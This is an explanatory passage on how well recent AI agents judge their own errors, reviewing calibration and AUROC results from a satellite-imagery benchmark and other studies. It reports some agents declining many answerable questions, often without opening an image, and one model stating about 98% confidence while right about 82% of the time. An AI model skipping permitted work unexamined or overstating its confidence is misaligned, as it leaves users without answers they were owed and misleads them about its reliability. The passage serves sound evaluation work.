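The best evidence on recent systems comes from a test of satellite image analysis. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (November 2026) gave twelve AI agents four decades of raw satellite data and asked about changes on the ground, such as forest loss or shrinking lakes. Each agent worked through 226 answerable questions three times and gave its confidence in each answer. The counts and gaps below are approximate, calculated from the paper's results.

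| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | Overconfidence gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 530 | 45 | 0.85 | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 589 | 76 | 0.84 | −20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 602 | 67 | 0.79 | −19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 569 | 42 | 0.79 | −5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 549 | 41 | 0.78 | −7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 601 | 67 | 0.76 | −5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 548 | 130 | 0.67 | +12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 274 | 126 | 0.67 | +1 |

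The four models not in the table had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75.

The earlier coding studies found overconfidence throughout, but the top six models were all underconfident, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 20 points. Recent models can still be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions as an agent with about 98% confidence but got about 82% right. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), however, the same model's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

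The satellite study gives no confidence intervals for its AUROCs. GPT-6 Astra's 0.78 depends on about 41 wrong answers. If all its answers were independent, the Hanley–McNeil formula would give an interval of ±0.06 to ±0.09. But the model can get the same question wrong in all three runs. If this were true of every question it missed, there would be only about 14 separate failures, and the interval could be as wide as ±0.15. The order of the top six is therefore very uncertain. The gap of 0.17 between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash is large enough to remain meaningful after allowing for repeated errors.

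Agents could decline to answer, so the AUROCs cover only the questions they answered. On questions about what is visible on the ground, GPT-6 Astra declined in 39% of its runs and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%, often without opening an image. These may well be the questions where their confidence would have been hardest to interpret.

Some types of question were also easier than others. On questions whose answers it could compute directly from the data, GPT-6 Sol averaged 88% confidence and was right 94% of the time. On questions that required mapping the land from images, it averaged 77% confidence and was right 80% of the time. Some of its AUROC must come from being more confident on the easier type.

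AUROC can be very different on another task. Freyer and colleagues tested a version of GPT-6 Luna that returns a probability for each option, and its AUROC on 1,271 medical exam answers was 0.895 (95% confidence interval 0.869 to 0.918), compared with 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna on the satellite questions. The exam offered fixed options and took the confidence from option probabilities, whereas the satellite agents had to analyse raw data and state their confidence as a number. Results also vary when the kind of confidence stays the same. Stated confidence from Gemini 3.5 Flash had AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.88 on three of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used to test XConf. On easy tests, a model may make too few errors to give any result, as GPT-6 Sol did on the exam questions of Madrid-García and colleagues.

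### Do stronger models know more about their failures?

Current AI systems can tell their successes from their failures to some extent. In May 2025, Tao and colleagues compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Larger models were generally better at ranking their correct answers above their wrong ones when confidence came from token probabilities or stated numbers. The smallest models' rankings were close to chance, and the gains levelled off among the larger models. Reasoning models had much better calibration and a slightly higher AUROC.

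When the confidence came from hedging words, small models sometimes had a higher AUROC than large ones because they often ignored the instructions. The judge model rated those replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, which raised the small models' AUROC even though they were no better at recognizing their own errors.

The satellite test fits the same pattern. Across its twelve models, AUROC and accuracy on answered questions have a rank correlation of about 0.8, but most of that comes from the gap between the six strongest models and the rest. Of those six, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest accuracy on answered questions, at about 93%, but neither had the highest AUROC.

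Barkan and colleagues found no general trend on coding tasks, and the reasoning models they tested did no better than the others at predicting the outcome of long repairs. Someone choosing between a weak and a strong model can expect the strong one to recognise its errors better. But general ability is a poor guide to which of two leading models will do this better, and the only way to find out is to test both on the work they will do.
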